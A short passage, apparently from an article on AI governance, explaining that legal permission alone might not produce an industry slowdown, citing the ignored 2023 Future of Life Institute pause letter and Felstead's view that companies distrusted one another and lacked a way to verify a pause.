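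Legal permission alone might not produce a slowdown. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead attributes this to mistrust, since no company could be confident that the others would stop too. An exemption would have let them discuss the problem, but they would still have needed a way to check on one another.
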